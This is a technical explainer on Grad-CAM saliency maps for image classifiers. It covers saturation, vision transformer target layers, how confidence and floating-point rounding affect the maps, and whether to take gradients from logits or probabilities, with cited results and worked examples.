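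Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, ran both methods on VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose heads have hidden layers, and on ResNet-50, whose head has none. They computed insertion and deletion on 5,000 ImageNet images, and localisation on 500 images from the MS-COCO dataset labelled "zebra" or "stop sign". The last column of the table gives the overlap between the map's highest-ranked pixels and the object.

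| Network | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ablation-CAM | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet | Ablation-CAM | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Ablation-CAM | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

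The localisation results fit the prediction. Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on both networks with hidden layers in the head and matched it on ResNet-50, and two other localisation measures show the same pattern. The insertion and deletion results do not fit, since the two methods tied on AlexNet and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on VGG-16. Insertion and deletion matter more here because the complaint about saturation concerns what the network used, not where the object is.

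Even the better localisation on VGG-16 and AlexNet need not come from avoiding saturation. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within a channel, which discards their variation, and removing a whole channel can switch hidden units on as well as off. Either effect could make the two methods' results differ without any saturation.

The tie on ResNet-50 is also less clear-cut than it looks. Ablation weights and gradient weights differ there even though nothing in the network's head can saturate, because removing a channel lowers the class score by $w_k^c$ times the channel's mean, whereas the gradient is proportional to $w_k^c$ alone. The extra factor of the mean barely affected the evaluation scores on ResNet-50, but it might matter more on VGG-16, which has a different depth, accuracy and grid size.

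Saturation may still hurt Grad-CAM's performance on VGG-16, but evidently not enough to make it score worse than Ablation-CAM on insertion or deletion.

### Zero gradients in vision transformers

A gradient can also be zero because the activation has no influence on the score. Vision transformers are a common example. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. A series of blocks then updates the tokens, and an attention step in each block lets every token take in information from the others. Many of these networks add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and pass only this token to the final classifier.

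The logit does not depend on the patch tokens after the last block, so their gradients are exactly zero and Grad-CAM with this target layer yields a blank map. The patches may well have determined the prediction, but their information had already passed into the class token through attention. Cheng (2025) adds that the patch tokens of the last layer are untrained, since the classifier never uses them.

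The remedy is to choose an earlier target layer. The *cam visualization* guide for MMPretrain, an image classification library, instructs users not to use the output of the last attention block in such networks. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative, also used in the pytorch-grad-cam library, which takes the tokens after a block's first normalisation step, just before attention. In the last block, the patch tokens at that point can still affect the class token, so they have gradients. Software then drops the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each dimension of the token vectors as a channel.

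Moving the target layer removes the trivial zeros but leaves a nonlinear head, with an attention step and further hidden units, where real saturation is possible. For example, the softmax that distributes attention among the tokens is nearly flat when one token has almost all of the weight. Swin Transformer, by contrast, has no class token. It averages its patch tokens after a final normalisation and applies a linear layer. If the target layer is the output of that normalisation, the logit's gradient is constant, as it is in a ResNet.

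Readers often cannot tell these cases apart from a published heatmap. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and most did not fully describe the adaptation. A faint or blank map in such a paper could come from saturation or from the choice of layer.

### How often does saturation occur?

The best-known evidence that saturation is widespread comes from whole networks rather than heads. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dimmed 30 random ImageNet photographs by multiplying all pixel values by a factor between 0 and 1. As the factor rose, GoogLeNet's probability for the top class flattened on every image, usually at only about 0.2. The logit and the activations of intermediate layers also flattened.

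One photograph shows how this can affect a pixel-level gradient map. GoogLeNet classified it as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of that area, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels with the largest gradients were irrelevant to the answer.

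Grad-CAM's weights on the same network would not have had this problem with the logit as the target score. GoogLeNet ends with a GAP layer and a linear layer, which cannot saturate, so its logit can flatten only if the last channels stop changing. The experiment therefore demonstrates saturation between the pixels and those channels, which is before the target layer, in a part of the network that Grad-CAM's backward pass does not reach.

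Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the dimming experiment with 2,500 images and three networks in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They recorded the factor at which the logit had covered 90% of the distance between its values for a blank image and the full image. The average was 0.28 for Inception-v3 (a later relative of GoogLeNet), 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19 (a slightly deeper version of VGG-16). VGG-19 is the only one of the three with hidden layers in its head, and its logit flattened last. The networks differ in many other ways, but this order doesn't support the idea that the head is the main source of flattening.

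In the same study, Miglani and colleagues found that the pixel gradients remained well above zero in magnitude even in the range where the score was flat. The slope of the logit along the path from dim to bright is a sum over all pixels, so large positive and negative terms can cancel. The gradients from the flat range were, however, of lower quality. Miglani and colleagues ranked the pixels once by the gradients from the steep range and once by those from the flat range, then compared how far the score fell when they removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. The difference between these two drops was only a little over half as large for the flat-range ranking as for the steep-range ranking. At least for pixels, saturation seems to produce misleading gradients more often than vanishing ones. The study left open what this means for other gradient-based methods.

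Buono and colleagues came closer to Grad-CAM by examining the target layer, using 25 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. They measured the cosine similarity between the layer's activations for the dimmed image and for the full one, and it leveled off quickly as brightness rose. But cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the activations, not their strength. In a ReLU network without additive constants, dimming an image by half would halve every activation and the logit. The similarity would stay at 1 as the image dimmed, even though nothing had saturated. Their curves therefore cannot show that the channel gradients vanish.

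Recent papers on new methods mostly repeat the claim. *CF-CAM* (2025) takes it from Wang and colleagues to motivate grouping similar channels. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) attributes incomplete coverage of objects to saturation in sigmoids and ReLUs. Neither paper reports how often an important channel loses its gradient, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this in current networks.

The nearest recent figures to a saturation rate are counts of blank maps. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for AI-generated product photographs on top of a vision transformer and ran 18 kinds of heatmap on it, all with the raw logit as the target score. Their version of Grad-CAM returned a map of zeros for 7 of 200 edited photographs and had no valid map for 9 of 60 fully generated ones. These counts can't be read as saturation rates, because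 a map is also blank when the gradients have not vanished but the weighted sum is negative in every cell, which the final ReLU sets to zero. Software faults can also produce blank maps. Another method in the same study, which needs the gradients of the attention weights, produced a blank map for every image because the attention code returned no gradients.

The gradients and the weighted sum before the ReLU would be enough to distinguish these causes of a blank map. Partial saturation is harder to detect because the map looks normal. Detecting it would require comparing each channel's gradient times its activation with the drop in the logit when that channel is removed. It would also require removing channels in groups, because when two channels carry the same evidence, removing only one can leave the logit almost unchanged.

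## Does a confident prediction weaken the map?

When a network is very sure of its answer, the gradient of the probability is close to zero, because a sigmoid or softmax is almost flat near a probability of 1. This shrinks the gradient by the same factor for every channel, and rescaling the map removes that factor. Confidence therefore causes trouble only when rounding errors interfere, or when software adds gradients or maps that have different factors. Many papers claim instead that the small gradient must weaken the map and that Grad-CAM fails on confident predictions.

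### Where the claim comes from

A common source for the claim is *Ablation-CAM*. Desai and Ramaswamy fine-tuned VGG-16 with a sigmoid output on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, which often show objects of several classes. To demonstrate the failure, they took the gradient of the sigmoid's output probability. They say they chose this set-up because they knew where a sigmoid saturates. They concede that Grad-CAM normally uses unnormalised scores, so the demonstration applies to a variant of the method.

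The demonstration also doesn't isolate the sigmoid's effect. The hidden layers in VGG-16's head can saturate regardless of what follows them, so they could also cause a poor map for a confident prediction. Computing a second map from the logit for the same photograph would help to separate the two causes. If that map were just as poor, the sigmoid would not be the cause.

Later papers repeat the claim without the concession. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) write that Grad-CAM fails to give "worthy explanations in highly confident scenarios" because of gradient saturation, but they do not compare confident with less confident predictions. Their averages over 2,000 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 also show no sign of the problem. Average Drop was 89.69% for Grad-CAM and 90.07% for Score-CAM, even though Score-CAM uses no gradients and so should have had an advantage. This is weak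 evidence, since every method they tested scored between 89% and 91%.

The claim still matters in practice because some software uses probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas report finding Grad-CAM implementations that start from the softmax output, and warn that these gradients tend to vanish near saturation. According to its tutorial *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM*, the Python library ELI5 uses whatever output the model has, including a softmax. By contrast, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), the example on the Keras website, removes the softmax before computing anything.

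### The sigmoid multiplies every weight by the same number

Let $p = \sigma(z_c)$ be the probability that a sigmoid gives class $c$. By the chain rule, its gradient at any cell of any channel is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends only on the probability, not on the channel or the cell. Averaging over the cells leaves it in place, so every channel weight becomes $p(1-p)\,\alpha_k^c$. The factor is positive, so it does not change which cells the final ReLU sets to zero. The whole map is then

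$$L^c_{\text{prob}} = p(1-p)\,L^c_{\text{logit}}$$

Dividing each map by its own maximum cancels the factor, so in exact arithmetic a sigmoid at the output cannot change the shape of a Grad-CAM map. This is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental result, and it holds for any head, including one with hidden layers.

In the earlier worked example, two channels had weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the logit was 1 and the map had a single bright cell with the value 2. A sigmoid turns that logit into a probability of 0.73. Adding a constant of 9 to the logit raises the probability to 0.99995, although the channels supply the same evidence as before. In the map computed from the probability, the factor $p(1-p)$ is now about 0.000045, which reduces the bright cell from 2 to about 0.00009. After division by the maximum, the cell is 1, just as in the map computed from the logit.

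The factor is also symmetric around a probability of 0.5. It is equally small at 0.0001 and 0.9999, so if it ruined maps for confident predictions, it would equally ruin maps for classes the network considers very unlikely.

### Softmax adds a comparison with other classes

Softmax is slightly more complicated because every logit affects every probability. Lerma and Lucas derive the gradient of $p_c$ with respect to any activation $x$ in the network:

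$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

Here $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i$ is the class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Separating the term for class $c$ from the rest and taking out $1-p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{i \neq c} q_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right], \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_c}$$

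The numbers $q_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the rival classes' gradients. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is again the same for all channels and cancels. The remaining bracket contrasts the class with its rivals, so a softmax map can differ in shape from a logit map.

Confidence as such does not cause that difference in shape. The weight $q_i$ equals $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over the rivals, so it does not depend on $z_c$. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, the two rivals have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the top logit rises from 5 to 10 and the others stay the same, the factor falls from about 0.06 to 0.00046, but the rivals' weights do not change. The rescaled map also stays the same, as long as the gradients of the logits do.

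ELI5's tutorial contains a small test of this, using the cat-and-dog photograph from the Grad-CAM paper and MobileNetV2, a network with a GAP layer and one linear layer in its head. The tutorial computed maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" from the softmax output. The network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.81 and "tiger cat" 0.0048, so the factor p(1 − p) is about 32 times smaller for the cat. The map for "tiger cat" still marks the cat.

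The ELI5 tutorial then removes the softmax, redraws the map for "bull mastiff", and reports slight differences and brighter activations. A shared factor cannot explain the brightening, because the software rescales both maps to nearly the same maximum. The more likely cause is the softmax's comparison with rival classes. "Boxer", another breed of dog, had a probability of 0.098 and therefore a weight $q_i$ of about 0.52, so the softmax version partly removes what the two breeds have in common. Because the probability of "bull mastiff" was only 0.81, the two maps do not test the effect of extreme confidence.

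Lerma and Lucas made a related comparison on VGG-19, computing Grad-CAM maps from the logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability. In their example, the differences were barely visible. The gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so the probability and its logarithm should give identical maps after rescaling. Their scaling factors, $p_c(1-p_c)$ and $1-p_c$ respectively, differ greatly when $p_c$ is small, but neither affects the shape of the map.

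### Sums over several predictions

The factor cancels only if it is the same for everything that goes into a map. RSI Grad-CAM, a variant by Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the photograph. The network's confidence changes along the series, so when the gradients are of the probability, images on which the network is nearly certain have little influence on the map. Rescaling the map at the end cannot undo that. This fits Lerma and Lucas's observation that switching from the probability to its logarithm changed the RSI Grad-CAM map but barely changed the ordinary Grad-CAM map.

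A similar effect occurs in the original Grad-CAM paper when Selvaraju and colleagues apply the method to a network that writes captions. They take the gradient of the caption's log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Each word's gradient has its own factor $1-p$, so a word predicted with a probability of 0.99 has a factor of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a word predicted with a probability of 0.5. The map therefore depends mostly on the words that the network was unsure of. This may be an advantage, because many of the near-certain words are probably ones like "of", which follow from the sentence rather than the picture. But if the network is certain of "pizza" because the pizza is obvious in the picture, the map will understate the pizza's importance.

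Averaging maps from several images can cause the same distortion if the software does not rescale each map first. AiTLAS, an open-source toolbox for analysing satellite images, avoids this in its smoothing option. It computes maps for flipped and slightly darkened or brightened copies of an image, then rescales each map before averaging them.

### Rounding at extreme probabilities

In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so adding anything below half of that to 1 gives exactly 1. A sigmoid computes $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Once $e^{-z}$ falls below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, at a logit of about 16.6, the result is exactly 1. The backward pass then multiplies every gradient by the sigmoid's derivative, which is $1 \times (1-1) = 0$. All the channel weights are zero, so the map is blank and rescaling cannot recover it.

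This problem affects only very high probabilities. Close to 0, a 32-bit number can be as small as about $10^{-38}$ without losing precision, so a sigmoid's gradient survives down to a logit of about −87. With sigmoid outputs, extreme confidence in a class can therefore erase its map, as the popular claim says, but extreme confidence that the class is absent is much less likely to do so.

Softmax fails differently because only part of the gradient vanishes. The top class's probability also rounds to 1 when its lead over the rivals combined is about 16.6. In the standard backward pass, the gradient of $p_c$ with respect to its own logit is then $1 \times (1-1) = 0$, while its gradient with respect to a rival's logit is $-p_i$, which is tiny but nonzero. Every channel weight therefore loses the chosen class's contribution and keeps the rivals'. After rescaling, the map can look normal while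 showing only where the evidence against the rivals is, which would be harder to notice than a blank map. This is again an inference from the way software computes the gradient.

At lower precision, a sigmoid rounds to 1 at a smaller logit, about 7.6 in the common 16-bit format. The network in fchollet's example gives "African elephant" a logit of 9.86, but the comparison is rough because that network uses a softmax, whose output depends on how far the logit exceeds those of the other classes. Software also often computes the output in 32 bits even when the rest of the network runs in 16.

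### The constant in the rescaling step

Many programs divide the map by its maximum plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. A source code comment in an older version of ELI5 gives this reason and notes that the map's highest value therefore ends up slightly below 1. In the tutorial's map for "bull mastiff", the highest value is 0.99999865. If the constant was $10^{-7}$, the Keras default, the raw maximum was about 0.07 and the constant made no visible difference. If the raw maximum is close to $10^{-7}$, the constant roughly halves the map's brightness.

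The rescaling function in pytorch-grad-cam uses the constant $10^{-7}$, according to a copy of the file on Hugging Face. AiTLAS, which adapts the library's code, uses the same value. AiTLAS applies the function twice, first to each target layer's map and then to the average over layers, which makes the constant almost harmless. A map with a raw maximum of $10^{-10}$ peaks at only 0.001 after the first rescaling, but at 0.9999 after the second. The final peak falls to 0.5 only if the raw maximum is about $10^{-14}$.

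The table below shows the effect for a sigmoid output in 32-bit arithmetic, assuming the map computed from the logit has a maximum of 1.

| Logit | Probability | Factor $p(1-p)$ | Peak after one division | Peak after two divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.9999999 | about $10^{-7}$ | about 0.5 | 1.00 |
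| 17 | 1 (rounded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one division, the map starts to fade just before the sigmoid rounds to 1. If the raw logit map has a maximum of 0.01 instead of 1, the map fades to half brightness at a logit of about 11.5, where the probability is 0.99999. With two divisions, the map stays at full brightness until the sigmoid rounds to 1, which erases it.

Other programs handle small values differently. fchollet's example divides by the maximum without adding a constant, so any map with a positive maximum returns to full brightness. If the map is zero everywhere, the program divides 0 by 0 and returns "not a number" in every cell. The older ELI5 code divides all the gradients by their overall length before averaging them, which removes most of the shared factor. Dividing every gradient by the same number can make the heatmap less noisy only through the constants, although a comment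 in the code says that the division seems to reduce noise.

Variants of Grad-CAM can underflow at larger gradients than Grad-CAM itself. Grad-CAM++ uses the square and cube of each gradient, and the cube of a gradient below about $10^{-15}$ becomes zero in 32-bit precision. The code of TorchCAM, another Python library, includes a warning at this step about invalid values caused by this underflow.

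All of these numerical problems disappear if the software takes the gradient of the logit, because the backward pass then includes no sigmoid or softmax.

### The airliner test

Logit maps can still locate objects when the class probabilities are extreme. In one example from the Grad-CAM paper, VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a cat and a dog as an airliner. The alteration lowered the probability of "boxer" from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" from 0.10 to $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, but the maps for both classes still located the animals.

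This is a harsher test of the gradient than an ordinary confident prediction. At a probability of 0.9999, the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is about $10^{-4}$. For "boxer" it is $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$, about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller. The logit map is unaffected because its gradient does not contain this factor, but a map computed from the probability might well have disappeared. If the logit map peaked at 1, the probability map would peak at about $10^{-20}$. Even after two divisions with a constant of $10^{-7}$, its peak would be about 0.000001, which displays as black.

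Selvaraju and colleagues present the result as robustness to adversarial noise. It comes from a single photograph, and they show maps only for the two animals, not for "airliner", the class the network confidently predicted. Still, the test shows that an extreme probability does not by itself make a Grad-CAM map useless.

Someone who saw only the heatmap for "boxer" would probably conclude that the network had recognised a dog, when it had in effect ruled one out. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ means that the logit of "airliner" was about 46 higher than that of "boxer", but it does not show whether the first had risen or the second had fallen. If the alteration mainly raised the logit of "airliner", the evidence for a dog may have been nearly intact. The map for "boxer" can show where that evidence was, but not that the evidence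 for another class outweighed it.

### What rescaling hides

Rescaling removes the harmless factor $p(1-p)$, but it also removes real differences in strength between maps. In ELI5's tutorial, for example, the software draws a heatmap for "mud turtle" on the photograph of the cat and the dog, even though the picture contains no turtle and the class was not among the network's top five. The tutorial describes the maps for "mud turtle" and "window screen" as noisy, but their colour scale does not distinguish them from the map for the dog.

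The magnitude of the map before rescaling carries information, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues could use the raw maximum to reject absent classes in their modified pointing game. They add that c-MWP, which scored lower, highlights arbitrary regions for such classes. They used a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO for this test. With GoogLeNet's usual head, the cells of the map before the ReLU sum to the logit minus the bias, so it is unsurprising that the maximum was lower for classes with little support. On VGG-16 the cells have no such fixed relation to the logit, so a threshold on the maximum might work less well.

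Raw values are easier to interpret if the map is computed from the logit. If it is computed from a sigmoid's probability $p$, its maximum is small both when the evidence is weak and when it is overwhelming, because $p(1-p)$ is small in both cases. If such maps are displayed without rescaling, or on one colour scale for many images, those for the most confident predictions look faint, although their pattern is unchanged.

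### Confidence and localisation in chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) measured how well saliency maps located abnormalities in chest X-rays and compared the maps with a benchmark set by human experts. The network's confidence was positively correlated with Grad-CAM's localisation performance, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Grad-CAM failed on confident predictions. The task was similar to the one in *Ablation-CAM*, because the network could report several abnormalities in one X-ray, much as the network in *Ablation-CAM* could report several objects in one photograph.

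The correlation is evidence against a general failure at high confidence, but it does not show that confidence improves the map. A large, clear abnormality is probably easier to recognise and to locate. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. If the network was also less confident about these, size and shape alone could produce the correlation. A modest loss of map quality at very high confidence could then go unnoticed, because the abnormalities in the confident cases would also be easier to locate.

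The benchmark also measures localisation rather than faithfulness, so a correct map would score poorly if the network relied on something outside the abnormality, such as a chest tube inserted to treat it. A more direct test would compute maps from both the logit and the probability for the same images, group the images by confidence, and compare the two maps' deletion and insertion scores within each group. No later study appears to have done this. For a sigmoid output, the two maps should be algebraically identical unless the probability is so close to 1 that rounding or the constant in the rescaling step changes the result.

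## Should the gradient come from the logit or the probability?

With a sigmoid output, the logit and the probability give the same map after rescaling, apart from rounding. With softmax, they can rank the channels in opposite orders because each probability depends on every logit. Researchers disagree about which ranking is right, and much of the disagreement is about what a heatmap should show.

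### Two questions about the same channels

If Grad-CAM starts from the softmax probability $p_c$, the weight of channel $k$ becomes

$$p_c(1-p_c)\left[\alpha_k^c - \sum_{i \neq c} q_i\,\alpha_k^i\right]$$

$\alpha_k^i$ is the channel's weight when the gradient is taken from the logit of class $i$, and $q_i$ is again rival $i$'s share of the leftover probability. Rescaling removes the factor in front of the bracket. The bracket is the channel's effect on the logit of class $c$ minus its average effect on the rivals' logits, with the most likely rivals weighted most heavily. A channel that raises all logits equally therefore gets a weight of zero.

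*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" and places Grad-CAM under the first. A map computed from the logit shows what raises the class's score, while one computed from the probability shows what favours the class over its rivals.

Suppose a network distinguishes boxers, bull mastiffs and teapots. One of its channels responds to a dog's face and another to white markings on the chest, and both are equally active. The logits give these weights:

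| Class | Probability | Channel 1 (face) | Channel 2 (markings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Bull mastiff | 0.09 | 2 | −1 |
| Teapot | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The logit map for "boxer" ranks the face first, 2 to 1. For the probability map, the rivals' shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the bracket is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 for the face and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for the markings, which puts the markings first. Both rankings are correct, because the face contributes most to the boxer score but raises the bull mastiff score just as much, so it hardly helps to tell the breeds apart.

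Raising the probability of "boxer" to 0.9999, with the rivals in the same proportion, shrinks both weights about 900-fold but leaves this ranking unchanged.

### Adding the same quantity to every logit

The main argument for using probabilities is that logits are partly arbitrary. Adding the same quantity $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^t$ cancels in the softmax. Lerma and Lucas point out that $t$ may depend on the image. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on every image and still have very different logit gradients.

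In the example, lowering channel 1's weight by 2 for all three classes changes its weights to 0, 0 and −2. The face disappears from the logit map for "boxer", although no prediction changes. The bracket for the face is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, as before. Lowering the weights by 3 instead would turn the face into evidence against "boxer". This reversal is the same shift with a larger constant, although Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, call it "sign collapse" and treat it as a separate fault.

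In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a network from VGG-19. They summed the activations of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In their examples, the logit maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog moved to the top left corner, while the probability maps stayed where they were. Someone who saw only the logit maps might conclude that the network relied on a watermark in the corner.

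It is puzzling that the bright area in these examples appears in the corner. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, so a term that depends on one corner should raise the weights of all channels by about the same amount. The map would then brighten wherever the layer is most active, which need not be the corner. The code may have kept a separate gradient for each cell instead of averaging. Either way, the logit map changes while the predictions stay the same, which is enough for the argument.

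Lerma and Lucas suggest that a shift could also arise unintentionally, because it doesn't change the training loss. For the same reason, ordinary training doesn't push the weights toward one. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - t_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These values sum to zero over the classes, so in plain gradient descent the updates to a channel's last-layer weights do too, and the average weight over all classes stays at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this average further. A large shift is therefore more likely in a network that someone has altered, or trained with an extra objective, than in a standard one.

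Lerma and Lucas also use the loss to argue for probabilities. For an image of class $c$, the loss is $-\log p_c$, so the gradient of $p_c$ alone determines how an activation affects the loss. With logits, the gradients for all classes are needed. This is a good reason to use probabilities to explain what made the network's answer right or wrong, but not to find all the evidence for a dog.

### A probability map as a sum of differences

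Cai states the contrast in terms of whole maps. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM map computed from the logit of class $c$, before the final ReLU. Cai's Theorem 3 gives the map computed from the probability as

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\,(E_c - E_i)$$

The theorem follows from the softmax gradient because Grad-CAM's averaging and weighted sum are both linear, and it holds for any target layer. (Some middle lines of Cai's proof have the sign reversed, but the result is right.) For "boxer", the difference from the bull mastiff map has nine times the weight of the difference from the teapot map.

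Cai illustrates the theorem with ResNet-18 and a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. With "tiger cat" as the target, the logit map also highlights the dog, while the probability map highlights only the cat. The target layer is directly before the GAP layer, so the logit map divides the logit exactly among the cells. The bright cells on the dog therefore did raise the "tiger cat" logit, perhaps because the two animals share features such as fur. Cai calls the logit map incorrect, but that is true only if the map is meant to explain why the network might predict "tiger cat" rather than "boxer".

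Another of Cai's photographs shows an axolotl, which the network identifies with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not. This failure is consistent with the rounding problem described earlier and is not evidence against comparing classes.

### The case for the logit

Taking the gradient from the logit avoids the rounding problem. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they concede that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits.

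A logit map also does not depend on which other classes the network has. Deleting the "bull mastiff" output from the example leaves "teapot" as the only rival. The bracket for "boxer" then becomes 2 for the face and 1 for the markings, the same weights that the logit gives. This reverses the ranking in the probability map, although the photograph, the channels and the boxer score are unchanged. Such dependence on the other classes is appropriate if the question is about the choice between the available classes, but it makes the probability map a poor guide to where the boxer is.

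Cai's measurements also favour the logit over the probability. The table gives results for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 with the ImageNet validation images. Cai proposes ReST as a compromise between the two scores.

| Target score | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Drop when the highlighted regions are masked (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
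|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 23.72 | 42.20 | 27.58 | 77.80 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 21.41 | 38.89 | 28.87 | 76.38 |
| ReST | 18.71 | 33.92 | 51.90 | 38.68 | 77.22 |

The logit did better than the probability in every column, although the three confidence measures use probabilities and might be expected to favour probability maps. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) raises this objection to a paper by Y. Wang and X. Wang that proposed contrastive explanations, and calls it obvious that a method starting from the probability will win when it is also scored by the probability. Cai's figures show that probability maps do not necessarily win under such scoring for Grad-CAM, at least on this network.

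### Log-probability and ReST

Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. As explained earlier, it gives the same rescaled map as the probability. Its gradient still contains the factor $1-p_c$, which causes the problems at high confidence.

Cai's ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class) adds the logit back:

$$U = z_c + \ln p_c$$

The resulting channel weight is

$$\alpha_k^c + (1-p_c)\left[\alpha_k^c - \sum_{i \neq c} q_i\,\alpha_k^i\right]$$

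The extra $\alpha_k^c$ keeps the map from vanishing. In Cai's two photographs, ReST highlights the axolotl and stays on the tiger cat. But the competing classes affect the weights less as confidence grows. In the boxer example, the weights are 2.02 and 1.19 at a probability of 0.9, and at 0.9999 they are almost equal to the logit's weights of 2 and 1. For confident predictions, ReST therefore produces nearly the same map as the logit. The shift argument also still applies to ReST, since it contains $z_c$.

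This makes ReST's large lead in Average Drop surprising. If ReST and the logit give nearly the same map for confident predictions, the less confident ones would have to account for almost all of the difference between 30.20 and 18.71. Complexity, which measures how bright a map is overall, also rises from 27.58 to 38.68 with ReST. Brighter maps leave more of the image visible, which lowers Average Drop even if the map is no better at choosing regions. The logit is slightly ahead on the combined score, which takes complexity into account. The ReST row is identical to the one Cai reports elsewhere for ShapleyCAM, a variant with second-order weights, but this matters little because Grad-CAM's own results with ReST are very close (18.73 and 77.10).

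### Comparing the class with selected rivals

Another approach is to subtract rival logits directly, without a softmax. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, designed theirs for fine-grained classification, such as telling bird species apart. For a target class $c$ and a similar class $d$, the channel weight is

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The user chooses $\gamma$, the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and larger values concentrate the map on details that distinguish the classes. By default $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the method averages the weighted sums for the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting finished heatmaps gives noisier results, because the ReLU has already removed their negative parts.

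In one example photograph of a blue grosbeak, the logit maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala" (another blue bird) are almost the same and cover mainly the body. Finer-CAM marks the wings, whose colour differs between the species.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues introduce the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. With 5% of the pixels removed, Finer-CAM raised Grad-CAM's relative drop on two bird datasets, from 0.174 to 0.192 on Birds-525 and from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB-200, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a dataset of cars. The ordinary deletion score improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on Birds-525 and stayed at 0.024 on the other two.

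The relative drop favours Finer-CAM because it measures the effect the method is designed to produce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only with the second-ranked class directly optimises this measure, and that version scored highest on Birds-525, at 0.198. They regard the whole deletion curve as uninformative when the relevant details are small. The results support using Finer-CAM to explain why a model chose one species over another, but they give little reason to prefer it for explaining predictions in general.

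Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, subtract a summary of all the rival logits. They try three summaries for a network with $C$ classes:

$$\beta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i \neq c} z_i, \qquad \beta_{\max} = \max_{i \neq c} z_i, \qquad \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i \neq c} e^{z_i}\right)$$

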